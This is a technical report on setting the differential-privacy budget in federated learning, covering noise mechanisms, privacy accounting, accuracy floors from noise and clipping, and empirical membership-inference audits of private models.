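# Choosing the Privacy Budget for Noise-Based Differential Privacy in Collaborative Learning

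## The privacy budget and how noise enters shared training

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that any given output of an algorithm is nearly as likely whether or not one particular person's data went in. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets how close the two likelihoods must be. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more random noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for statistical databases. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it because a trained model can reveal details of its training data.

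Choosing ε is especially awkward in collaborative learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their raw data. The usual form is federated learning, which dates from around 2016 and began with mobile phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes how each participant, or client, keeps its data, computes an update to the shared model and sends only that update to a central server. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. Private information can still leak, because a dishonest server could infer details from a single client's update, and the finished model can memorise rare phrases or records. DP addresses leakage from the model.

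### The definition

Take two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they are identical except for one record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped. Leaving δ aside, one record can therefore raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) note in their survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that only a randomized algorithm can meet the condition, except in trivial cases.

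The second number, δ (delta), is a very small probability by which the ε bound may fail. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide, uses a worst case to explain how small δ should be. Suppose that each record, if present, triggers with probability δ some output that could not occur without it. Anyone who sees that output knows the record was there. With n records, the expected number of such exposures is nδ, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. For 100,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow one expected exposure, which is too many. The Gaussian noise common in machine learning fails less abruptly, since its overshoots of ε are mostly slight and large ones are extremely rare.

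The definition of "neighbour" also varies. Under the add-or-remove convention, D′ has one record more or fewer than D. Under the replace-one convention, one record in D is swapped for a different one, which amounts to a removal plus an addition. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong for the same ε, so two systems that both report ε = 5 may differ in strength by about a factor of two if they use different conventions.

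### Sensitivity and the two kinds of noise

The amount of noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change that one record can make to the result. A count has sensitivity 1, but a sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity because one person could have any income. The standard remedy is clipping, in which the analyst sets a maximum and reduces every larger value to it.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution with scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε, which gives ε-DP with δ = 0. For a count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. The noise does not depend on the size of the dataset, so an error of 14 that would make a count of 50 useless is negligible in a count of five million. This explains much of the difference between small and large collaborations described later in this report.

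The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the normal distribution instead. In its classical form, valid for ε below 1, the standard deviation is the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), divided by ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵ that is about 4.8 times the sensitivity over ε, which is worse than Laplace noise for a single count. Gaussian noise has the advantage when the output is a long list of numbers, because Laplace noise scales with the sum of the absolute changes across the list, while Gaussian noise scales with the Euclidean length of the change. An update to a model with a million parameters may have a Euclidean length of 1 but absolute changes that add up to 1,000. Each parameter would then need Laplace noise of scale 1,000/ε, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8/ε.

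### From ε to a risk

An exponent is hard to weigh, but Bayes' rule turns it into something closer to a risk. The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, sets up the strongest attacker possible, one who knows every record in the dataset except the target's and wants to learn whether the target is in it. Let p be the attacker's suspicion beforehand. After seeing the output, and ignoring δ, the attacker's suspicion can rise to at most

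e^ε p / (e^ε p + 1 − p).

An attacker who starts at 10% can therefore reach at most about 23% at ε = 1 and about 99% at ε = 7. The ceiling moves with the starting point:

| ε | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% | above 99.9% |

The upper bounds change most between ε = 1 and ε = 7, where many practical budgets fall. They apply to the worst-case output, and real attackers usually know far less than the attacker assumed here. Practitioners disagree about acceptable values of ε in large part because they give different weight to the gap between this worst case and realistic attacks.

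### One round of noisy federated averaging

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) combines DP with federated averaging, the standard method of federated training. In its simplest form, one round works as follows.

1. The server selects a cohort of m clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while and subtracts the model it received from the result. The difference is its update, a list of numbers as long as the model.
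3. The client clips the update. If its length exceeds a limit C, the clip norm, the client scales the whole list down until its length is exactly C.
4. The server sums the clipped updates.
5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every number in the sum. The factor z is the noise multiplier.
6. The server divides by m, applies the result to the shared model and begins the next round.

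Clipping ensures that adding or removing one client changes the sum by a length of at most C, the clip norm, so the sensitivity is C. Because the noise is scaled to z times the sensitivity, privacy depends on z and not on C. Accuracy depends on both. A low clip norm shortens most updates and biases the average, while a high one leaves them intact but adds more noise. McMahan and colleagues tune the clip norm by experiment.

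The last step divides by the cohort size m, so the noise in the average has standard deviation zC/m and shrinks as the cohort grows. With z = 10 and 6,500 phones in the cohort, the noise on each parameter is about 0.0015C. With ten hospitals, it is C, the maximum length allowed for a client's entire update. Noise that large slows training and can stop it from reaching a useful accuracy.

Later computation on the noisy sum cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the raw data again. This property, called invariance to post-processing, means that the guarantee also covers the updated model, its copies and its predictions.

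### Adding up the rounds

Each training round releases something new about the same clients. Composition is the accounting for these repeated releases, and its simplest rule is to add up the ε values and the δ values. At z = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one round has an ε of about 0.48, so this rule gives a hundred rounds an ε of about 48 and a δ of 10⁻³. That greatly overestimates the privacy loss, because the noise is independent from round to round and an output that favours the attacker in one round is often offset by an unfavourable one in the next.

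Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a better scale, zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), with a parameter ρ (rho). It limits the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with a given record in the data and its probability without it. Under pure ε-DP, this loss can never exceed ε. Under ρ-zCDP, it must behave roughly like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses are possible but quickly become improbable as they grow. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions with and without the record, a measure of how far apart they are, may not exceed ρα for any α above 1.

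The scale suits Gaussian noise exactly. Noise of standard deviation σ on a result of sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). In federated averaging Δ is C and σ is zC, so each round costs 1/(2z²). The ρ values add, and if every client takes part in all T rounds the total is

ρ = T/(2z²).

Bun and Steinke also show how to convert ρ back to ε and δ. For any δ, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-DP with ε at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With z = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 rounds give ρ = 0.5 and an ε of about 5.3, while 400 rounds give ρ = 2 and an ε of about 11.6. Quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles ε, whereas simple addition would quadruple it. Keeping ε at 5.3 for 400 rounds would require raising z to 20.

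These figures use the add-or-remove convention. Under replace-one, a client's update could reverse direction, so the sensitivity would be 2C and the figure for the same hundred-round training run would be 11.6.

The formula also assumes that every client takes part in every round. If the server draws a small random cohort from a large population, an attacker cannot tell which rounds a given person took part in, and the privacy loss falls steeply. For a million users, with about 1,000 sampled at random in each round and z = 1, McMahan and colleagues calculated that ε is 1.17 after one round and 1.28 after a thousand. With full participation and the same noise and δ, ε would be above 670 after a thousand rounds.

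That discount is often unavailable. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe training for Google's mobile keyboard and explain that phones join only when they are charging and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot guarantee a uniformly random sample. In a group of hospitals or banks, every member typically joins every round, so the full-participation formula applies.

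Even there it gives an upper bound. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates exact values for Gaussian noise using a parameter μ, which equals √T/z for these runs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 4.4 for the 100-round run (μ = 1) and about 10 for the 400-round run (μ = 2). The tables also bound membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from the model whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker who wrongly flags one in a thousand non-members can correctly identify at most 1.8% of members after 100 rounds and 13.8% after 400. The 100-round limit is about 18 times the false-alarm rate, whereas an ε of 4.4 alone would permit a factor of about 81.

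A single pair of ε and δ can thus make Gaussian noise look weaker than it is. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give a more extreme example from a published image-classification run. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the full analysis shows that an attacker can find at most 61% of members, while the bound from the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%. They also warn against comparing ε values computed at different δ, because a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

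### The unit of privacy

So far, "one record" has meant whatever the guarantee protects. In practice, someone has to choose that unit, and the choice can matter more than the size of the privacy budget. Record-level DP protects one training example, such as one patient's scan. Device-level DP protects everything on one phone, and user-level DP protects everything one person contributed. The last two are the same only if each person uses one device.

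OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a reference page from a registry of DP deployments, gives the example of a taxi dataset in which each person may take up to ten trips. Protecting single trips rather than whole people cuts the noise to a tenth at the same ε, but an observer might then learn roughly how often someone rides. A record-level guarantee becomes much weaker when converted to cover everything a user contributes. Ponomareva and colleagues start with a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻²⁴ and let each user contribute up to 20 examples, which gives a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 at δ of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

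The right unit of privacy depends on who the clients are. The data on a phone usually belongs to one person, so the natural unit is the client. In a consortium of institutions, each record usually belongs to a different person. *DP-BREM* (2023), which proposes a training method for such consortia, protects the individual record for that reason. Hiding a whole hospital's participation would also hurt accuracy, since the noise is spread over few hospitals and there is no random sampling to reduce the amount needed. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) argues on these grounds for letting each institution protect its own records, with its own ε and δ.

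Record-level protection usually relies on DP-SGD, a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for each record, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model. It clips each gradient to a norm of at most C, sums them and adds noise of standard deviation zC. The calculation is the same as in the federated round, with records in place of clients.

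### Who adds the noise

In the round described above, the server adds the noise. This is central DP, in which a trusted party combines the raw contributions and then randomises the result. Central DP needs the least noise, as the US standards institute NIST points out, but contributors must trust the server. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, reduces the trust required, but contributors still rely on the server to add the noise honestly.

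Local DP removes that reliance because each client randomises its own contribution before sending it. In Ted's example, a survey on illegal drug use, each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and let the second flip determine whether they answer "yes" or "no". A drug user therefore says "yes" with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. A single answer doesn't prove whether the respondent uses drugs, but if 400 out of 1,000 people answer "yes", the surveyor can still estimate that about 30% of respondents do.

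Local DP adds more noise to the average than a trusted server would, and the ratio grows with the number of clients. If each of m clients adds noise of standard deviation zC to its own update, the noise in the average is zC/√m, compared with zC/m when a trusted server adds it once to the sum. With 10,000 clients, that is a hundred times more. Distributed DP aims to avoid this extra noise. Each client adds a small share of the noise, too little to protect it alone, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total. The protection therefore depends on the security of the aggregation.

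Institutions can also use a middle arrangement. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021), everything a hospital sends out must satisfy record-level DP. Patients then have to trust their own hospital, which already holds their records, but not the server or the other hospitals.

### Settings that depend on one another

Anyone planning such a run must choose ε, δ, the clip norm C, the noise multiplier z, the number of rounds T, the cohort size m and the unit of privacy, and some of these choices determine others. Suppose ten hospitals want to hide each member's participation at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over a hundred rounds. By the zCDP formula, z must be about 49, which puts noise of 4.9C on every parameter of the average. Training for only ten rounds lowers z to about 15.5 and the noise to 1.55C, which is still larger than any hospital's entire update. If 6,500 phones all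 took part in each of the hundred rounds, z would again be about 49, but the noise would be less than 0.008C.

The hospitals could reach a similar noise level by changing the unit of privacy to a single record. If each has 2,000 patients and adds its own noise at every step, the noise in the joint average is again about 0.008C. But C is now the limit on one record's gradient, and a hundred rounds allow only a hundred gradient steps.

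## Why noise slows training and caps accuracy: noisy federated averaging

With 6,500 phones and a hundred rounds, hiding each phone's participation at ε = 1 required noise of less than 0.008C on each parameter. The server adds noise to every parameter, so in a model with 2.4 million parameters the noise vector is almost 12C long, while the average of the clipped updates is at most C long. Training can still succeed at this ratio, under conditions we can work out with simple arithmetic.

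### Signal against noise

A list of d independent random numbers, each with standard deviation s, has a Euclidean length close to s√d. In noisy federated averaging s is zC/m, so the noise in the average update is about zC√d/m long. The signal is the average of m updates, each no longer than C. It reaches length C only if all the updates point the same way, and in practice they partly cancel. The noise is therefore at least

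z√d/m

times as long as the signal. The clip norm drops out because raising it lengthens both.

Google's smallest keyboard language models have 2.4 million parameters. With the 6,500 phones per round and z = 7 that Xu and colleagues used, the ratio is about 1.7, though this figure is only illustrative because their algorithm correlates the noise across rounds. For four institutions training a model with 100,000 parameters at z = 1, the ratio is about 79.

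Xu and colleagues also tested whether z/m determines final accuracy. They compared runs with 500 phones and z = 0.54 against runs with 6,500 phones and z = 7, which have the same z/m. On more than three language tasks, final accuracy was similar, or slightly better with the larger cohort.

Training can still make progress when the noise-to-signal ratio is above 1, because the noise points in a new random direction each round while the useful part of the update keeps roughly the same direction. Over T rounds, the signal grows as T and the noise only as √T, so the ratio falls to z√d/(m√T).

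Privacy takes that gain back. T rounds with every client cost ρ = T/(2z²), so a fixed budget requires z = √(T/(2ρ)). Put that into the ratio and T cancels:

√d/(m√(2ρ)).

At ρ = 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio is √d/m. It is 0.24 for the phones and 79 for the four institutions, regardless of the number of training rounds. To bring their ratio down to 1, the institutions would need ρ = 3,125, or an ε of roughly 3,500.

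### The floor

That calculation treats the signal as constant. In real training, the signal shrinks as the model approaches a good solution but the noise does not, so noise limits the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

A standard argument from optimisation theory makes the limit precise. Let f(x) be the training loss averaged over all clients, where x is the list of d parameters. Its gradient ∇f(x) shows how steeply the loss changes, and has length zero wherever the loss is flat, as at a minimum. Assume that f is L-smooth, which means that the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance the model moves. Assume also that every client joins every round and takes one gradient step, and that no gradient is longer than C, so clipping has no effect. Each round then moves the model by

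x ← x − η(∇f(x) + noise),

where η (eta) is the step size. Smoothness guarantees that the loss after the step is, on average, at most

f(x) − η‖∇f(x)‖² + (Lη²/2)(‖∇f(x)‖² + d·z²C²/m²).

The term with the minus sign is the progress made by going downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and d·z²C²/m² is the average squared length of the noise. As long as η is at most 1/L, at least half the progress survives the part of the overshoot that comes from the gradient itself. Now add up all T rounds. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Rearranging gives

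average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lη·d·z²C²/m².

The first term measures how much of the descent remains, and it shrinks with more rounds or larger steps. The noise term shrinks only with smaller steps. Noise therefore slows training, because with smaller steps the model needs more rounds to make the same progress.

Without privacy, z is zero and enough rounds bring the bound as close to zero as anyone likes. Under a fixed budget, z² = T/(2ρ), and the noise term becomes LηT·dC²/(2ρm²). The product ηT now appears in both terms, dividing one and multiplying the other. The best compromise is ηT = 2m√(Δρ)/(C√(Ld)), where the bound equals

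2C√(ΔLd)/(m√ρ).

The number of rounds has disappeared again. If the number doubles, the best step size halves, and the model makes the same total movement in smaller steps under stronger noise. Extra rounds therefore cannot lower this floor, though other changes can:

- Doubling the number of clients halves it.
- Halving it through the budget alone takes four times the ρ, or roughly twice the ε.
- A model with a quarter of the parameters also halves it.
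- A better starting point, for instance from pretraining on public data, lowers Δ.

If 2LΔ = C², smoothness guarantees that the squared gradient is at most C² before training starts. At ρ = 0.5 the floor is then 2C²√d/m, which is about half of C² for the 6,500 phones and about a twentieth of C² for 65,000 phones. For the four institutions it is 158C², far above the starting bound, so the convergence guarantee is uninformative.

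This floor is part of an upper bound, so a real run can do better. A small gradient also does not by itself mean an accurate model. Still, other analyses give the same dependence on d, m and ε. For federated averaging with several local steps and random cohorts, *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) obtains a best rate of √d/(Nε), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of clients.

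An error bound can seem to have no floor if it fixes the privacy budget of each round instead of the total. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) proves that the error of its method falls as 1/√T, but with a fixed budget per round, the total ε grows roughly as √T. If the total is fixed instead, the noise constant in the bound grows as √T and cancels this decrease.

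*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of statistical estimation under differential privacy. Because the bound applies to every possible method, it is stronger evidence that privacy unavoidably reduces accuracy. Each client's effective sample size is the smaller of its real sample size and a cap that depends on the privacy parameters, so more data from that client does not help past the cap.

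Extra rounds can also do harm unless the step size is reduced to match. In *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025) assume a fixed step size and a bowl-shaped loss. One term of their bound shrinks geometrically with each round, while the noise term grows in proportion to T. The bound therefore falls and then rises, and they find the best number of rounds by a simple search. The search needs constants, such as L, that are unknown for real networks, so practitioners usually choose C and T by trial.

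### When each client adds its own noise

The floor above assumes a trusted server. Local DP makes the norm of the averaged noise √m times larger for the same z, so the floor rises by that factor, to 2C√(ΔLd)/√(mρ). The convergence bound in *PAC-DP* (2026), which adapts the clip norm to each client's budget, depends on the number of clients in the same way.

With four institutions, local DP only doubles the ratio, from 79 to 158. With 6,500 phones, it raises the ratio about 81-fold, from 1.7 to roughly 134, which removes most of the benefit of a large cohort. Local DP needs 10,000 clients to match the floor that 100 clients reach with a trusted server.

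In *GraMFedDHAR*, Halder, Sen and Palit (2025) measured how training behaves when clients add the noise. They used data from 30 people doing seven physiotherapy exercises, recorded by two accelerometers, a depth camera and a pressure mat, and trained a neural network to identify the exercise over 50 federated rounds, with δ = 0.001. Without DP, the network passed 95% accuracy within a few rounds. At ε = 2.5 it reached about 90%. At ε = 0.1 it struggled to get past 50%, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The federated runs levelled off early, so a few more rounds would not have closed the gap.

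Some exercises lost more accuracy than others. At ε = 0.1, the network mistook subtle movements, such as pelvic tilts and prone punches, for more common-looking ones. At ε = 1, the few remaining errors were mostly between similar exercises. Adding clients to each round raised accuracy a good deal under tight budgets but only slightly under loose ones, which fits the arithmetic.

The ε labels on these results need caution. The run labelled ε = 0.5 used a noise multiplier of 1.42, and with full participation the zCDP formula gives an ε of about 31 for 50 such rounds. The label of 0.5 depends on a sampling rate of 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a dataset of 30 people. The accuracy figures are not entirely consistent either, because a separate comparison gives 95.6% at ε = 1.5, more than the curve reaches at ε = 2.5. The order of the curves is more reliable than their exact accuracy values.

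Local noise can reduce accuracy less when institutions protect single records, because each institution averages over its own records before adding noise. In the method of Hernandez and colleagues, the noise a client needs shrinks in proportion to the number of records it holds. Accuracy still drops when clients are small. The method was tested on Dermatology, a standard dataset of six skin diseases, with four clients that each had only a few dozen records. At a total ε of about 3.7, its macro-F1 score (an average over the classes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.505, compared with 0.919 without privacy. The best of the three private methods in the comparison reached 0.599.

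### Clients with different budgets

So far every client has had the same ε. In a real collaboration, one hospital may insist on a strict budget while another accepts a loose one. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) analyse this case in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*. In their setting, each client protects its own records with its own ε and δ, and adds the noise before sending anything to the server.

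Suppose two clients have equally large datasets, the server selects them equally often, and each trains on a random 10% of its data per step. By the formula in the paper, with δ = 10⁻⁵, a client at ε = 0.5 adds noise with about 32 times the variance of the noise from a client at ε = 10. The usual rule selects clients in proportion to how much data they hold, so it gives both the same chance of selection.

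Xu, Zhang and Huang split the bound on the training error into a clipping error, a vanishing error and a selection-and-privacy error. The clipping error comes from shortening gradients and remains no matter how many rounds are run. The vanishing error comes from the starting point and the randomness of sampling, and it disappears with more rounds. The selection-and-privacy error is the part the server can influence, and it contains two opposing terms. The privacy term sums, over all clients, the product of the squared selection probability, the client's noise variance and the number of parameters, so selecting a noisy client often increases the error disproportionately. The other term is the selection gap, the distance between the chosen probabilities and those proportional to data size. If the server avoids clients with strict privacy requirements altogether, it trains a model for the remaining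 clients instead of for everyone.

For ordinary neural networks, whose loss is not bowl-shaped, the noise part of this bound grows as the fourth root of T while the vanishing part shrinks at the same rate, so the bound eventually rises with more rounds, as Zhao and colleagues' bound does.

The proposed remedy lets the server choose the probabilities. Before training, each client reports its budget and dataset size. The server then minimises a combination of the selection gap and the privacy cost, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Clients with more data and looser budgets get higher probabilities. No client's probability drops to zero, because even a very noisy client can contribute if it is selected rarely enough.

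The experiments used ten clients per round and two comparison rules, one selecting clients by data size and the other selecting those with the highest current loss. On two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), the clients drew their privacy budgets at random between 0 and 1. The table gives test accuracy when all clients had similar data and when each client had data from only a few classes.

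| Dataset and split | Privacy-aware selection | By data size | By highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 68.7% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| MNIST, sorted by class | 67.6% | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| FashionMNIST, similar data | 53.5% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| FashionMNIST, sorted by class | 48.9% | 10.7% | 20.4% |

The improvement is large, but accuracy is still poor, since a small network without noise gets about 99% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gain depended on how much the budgets differed. When 30% of the budgets clustered around 0.5 and the rest around 10, the new rule was about 10 percentage points better. In one such test it reached 32.4% while the others stayed below 23%. When the clusters lay around 2 and 8, the gain was about 4 points.

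One drawback of the scheme is that a reported budget can itself reveal private information. Xu, Zhang and Huang give the example of a patient with a sensitive condition who picks a strict setting. A server that collects budgets could then guess who has sensitive data. The privacy guarantee covers the updates but not the choice of ε.

### Clipping error and uneven data

The derivation of the floor assumed that clipping has no effect. In practice, clipping usually introduces an error that is unrelated to the noise.

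If all clients send updates of the same length, clipping shortens them equally, so the average keeps its direction and a larger step size makes up for the lost length. If the lengths differ, clipping shortens only the long updates, and the average shifts towards the clients with short ones.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients and a model with one parameter, x. The clients' losses are ½(x − 4)², ½(2x − 1)² and ½(6x + 1)², and their sum is lowest at x = 0. There, the first two clients pull x up with strengths 4 and 2, and the third pulls it down with strength 6, so the pulls balance. If each pull is clipped to 1, the upward pulls total 2 and the downward pull is only 1, so the model moves away from the optimum and settles at x = 0.5, however long training continues.

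Clipping can also help. If each client trains to its own optimum before reporting back, plain averaging settles at x = 13/9. With clipping, the model settles at 2/3, which is closer to zero, because the limit stops any one client from moving the average too far.

Uneven data makes the lengths of client updates differ more. The shared model fits poorly for a client whose records come mostly from two classes, so that client sends a long update, while a client with typical data sends a short one. Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks with and without clipping, setting the clip norm at half the average update length and adding no noise. In the uneven version of EMNIST, another set of handwritten digits, each client had 230 examples of each of two digits and about five of every other digit. The table shows by how many points clipping reduced accuracy.

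| Network | Dataset | Loss with even data | Loss with uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EMNIST | 0.19 | 3.60 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.83 | 7.30 |
| ResNet-18 | EMNIST | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.55 |

Clipping lowered accuracy only a little for ResNet-18, the deeper of the two networks, because its clients' updates had similar lengths even when their data did not match. But ResNet-18 has 11.1 million parameters against AlexNet's 3.3 million, so it receives more noise. In a test on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data and ε = 1.5, noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by another 5.15 points and had no measurable effect on AlexNet's. The choice of network is therefore part of the privacy trade-off, because ResNet-18 lost less accuracy than AlexNet to clipping but more to noise.

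Clipping therefore adds a second error floor to the one from noise. In *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026), the clipping term in the bound does not depend on the number of rounds, and it disappears only if C is at least as large as the largest gradient. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) finds the same two floors for bowl-shaped losses, with the noise floor growing in proportion to the number of parameters. Raising C lowers the clipping floor but raises the noise floor, 2C√(ΔLd)/(m√ρ), in direct proportion. Uneven data increases the clipping error at any given C, so the best clip norm is higher, and so is the noise.

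### What the proofs assume

Convergence proofs for noisy federated averaging commonly assume that gradients never exceed some fixed length, so the analyst can set the clipping threshold C above that limit and ignore clipping. Real networks have no such limit, and raising C to avoid clipping increases the noise. Many proofs also assume bounded heterogeneity, where no client's gradient differs from the average by more than a fixed distance. This fails even for simple quadratic losses if the parameters can take any value. Others require a bowl-shaped loss, which some linear models have but neural networks do not, or leave out features of real deployments such as partial participation and several local steps.

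Smoothness is a less obvious problem. Networks that use the common ReLU activation have kinks in their loss, so they are not strictly smooth. Zhang and colleagues point out that even where a constant L exists, it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Since L appears in the floor, they advise using a network with enough structure to keep client updates similar but without too many layers or parameters.

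The clipping error reappears when gradients are not assumed to be bounded. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an example in which two clients each rescale their gradient to length 1. The rescaled gradients cancel exactly, so the model never moves from its starting point, even without added noise.

Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025), in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL*, propose a method that needs neither bounded gradients nor bounded heterogeneity. Each client keeps a memory of the updates it has sent. In each round it compares its new update with that memory, shrinks the difference to a length below 1 and adds noise. As the memory approaches the true update, the difference gets smaller and the shrinking distorts it less. The proof covers several local steps and random cohorts, though local steps add an error term that can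 grow as clients' data become less alike.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their method reached about 70% accuracy after 300 rounds at its best setting, with a network that ordinarily exceeds 90%. A poor choice of one tuning parameter cut that to between 55% and 60%. Using a random quarter of the clients in each round slowed progress per round but needed far fewer transmissions to reach 65% accuracy, about 1,200 compared with nearly 4,500 when every client took part.

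The floor remains even without the restrictive assumptions. When all m clients join every round, Shulgin and colleagues' bound on the squared gradient scales as √d/(√m·ε), the same dependence as in the simple derivation for clients that add their own noise.

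## What a stated budget protects against: the 2019 Jayaraman and Evans experiment and later audits

Noise reduces accuracy at any budget, so whoever sets ε needs to know how much protection it provides in return. The definition of differential privacy bounds only the worst case. For a more practical measure, Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained models at many budgets and then attacked them. *Beyond Membership* (2025), in its short history of the field, credits them with the first such measurement for DP-SGD.

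### The 2019 experiment

Jayaraman and Evans used two datasets with 100 classes each. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of everyday objects, which they compressed to 50 numbers per image. Purchase-100 contains customers' shopping records, grouped by buying style. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network with two hidden layers on 10,000 records from each dataset, with all the data stored in one place. They used DP-SGD with C = 1, varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ran every setting five times.

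At each ε, Jayaraman and Evans calculated the necessary noise under four rules for adding up the privacy loss over the training steps: simple addition, advanced composition, zCDP and Rényi DP (RDP). Advanced composition, an older theorem, lets the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps in return for a slightly larger δ. RDP bounds the Rényi divergence separately at each order α. Their RDP software also accounted for the random choice of batches, but their zCDP calculation did not.

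They ran three attacks on the finished models:

- In a membership attack designed by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data and learns from them how confidence differs between records a model has seen and records it has not.
- In a simpler membership attack by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker knows the model's average training loss and flags every record with a lower loss.
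- In an attribute attack, also by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker knows all of a record except one feature and picks the value whose loss comes closest to the average training loss.

Jayaraman and Evans measured leakage as the attacker's true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. They measured accuracy loss as the drop in test accuracy from the non-private model to the private one, divided by the non-private model's test accuracy.

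| Model and data | ε | Simple addition | Advanced composition | zCDP and RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90.7% | 93.5% | about 24% |
| Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 1,000 | 11.6% | 51.3% | about 2% |
| Network, Purchase-100 | 1,000 | 37.2% | 70.2% | close to 0 |

These losses occur even at loose budgets. On CIFAR-100, logistic regression under simple addition did no better than random guessing at any ε up to 10. RDP, which needs the least noise, brought it close to its non-private accuracy at ε = 50. The neural network on CIFAR-100 did not come close to its non-private accuracy under any rule, even at ε = 1,000.

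Measured leakage was lower than the theoretical limit. The bound Jayaraman and Evans used caps the attacker's score at e^ε − 1, which exceeds the highest possible score of 1 once ε passes 0.69, so it rules nothing out at larger budgets. At ε = 1,000, the best attack on the CIFAR-100 network scored only 0.40, and the same attack on logistic regression scored 0.10. They concluded that settings with little accuracy loss had guarantees too weak to be meaningful, while settings with strong guarantees produced useless models.

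That conclusion about accuracy depends partly on the experiment's set-up. With 10,000 training records and no pretraining, even the non-private models reached only 15.5% and 16.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Private training has since improved, but not enough to overturn the finding. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary in which the best results on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, were about 60% accuracy at ε of about 1 and just over 80% at ε of about 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy.

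### Same noise, smaller ε

Leakage at the same ε differed between the four accounting rules. On the CIFAR-100 network at ε = 1,000, the shadow-model attack scored 0.034 under simple addition, 0.219 under zCDP and 0.277 under RDP. In their conference abstract, Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the relaxed definitions, which need less noise, also increase the measured leakage.

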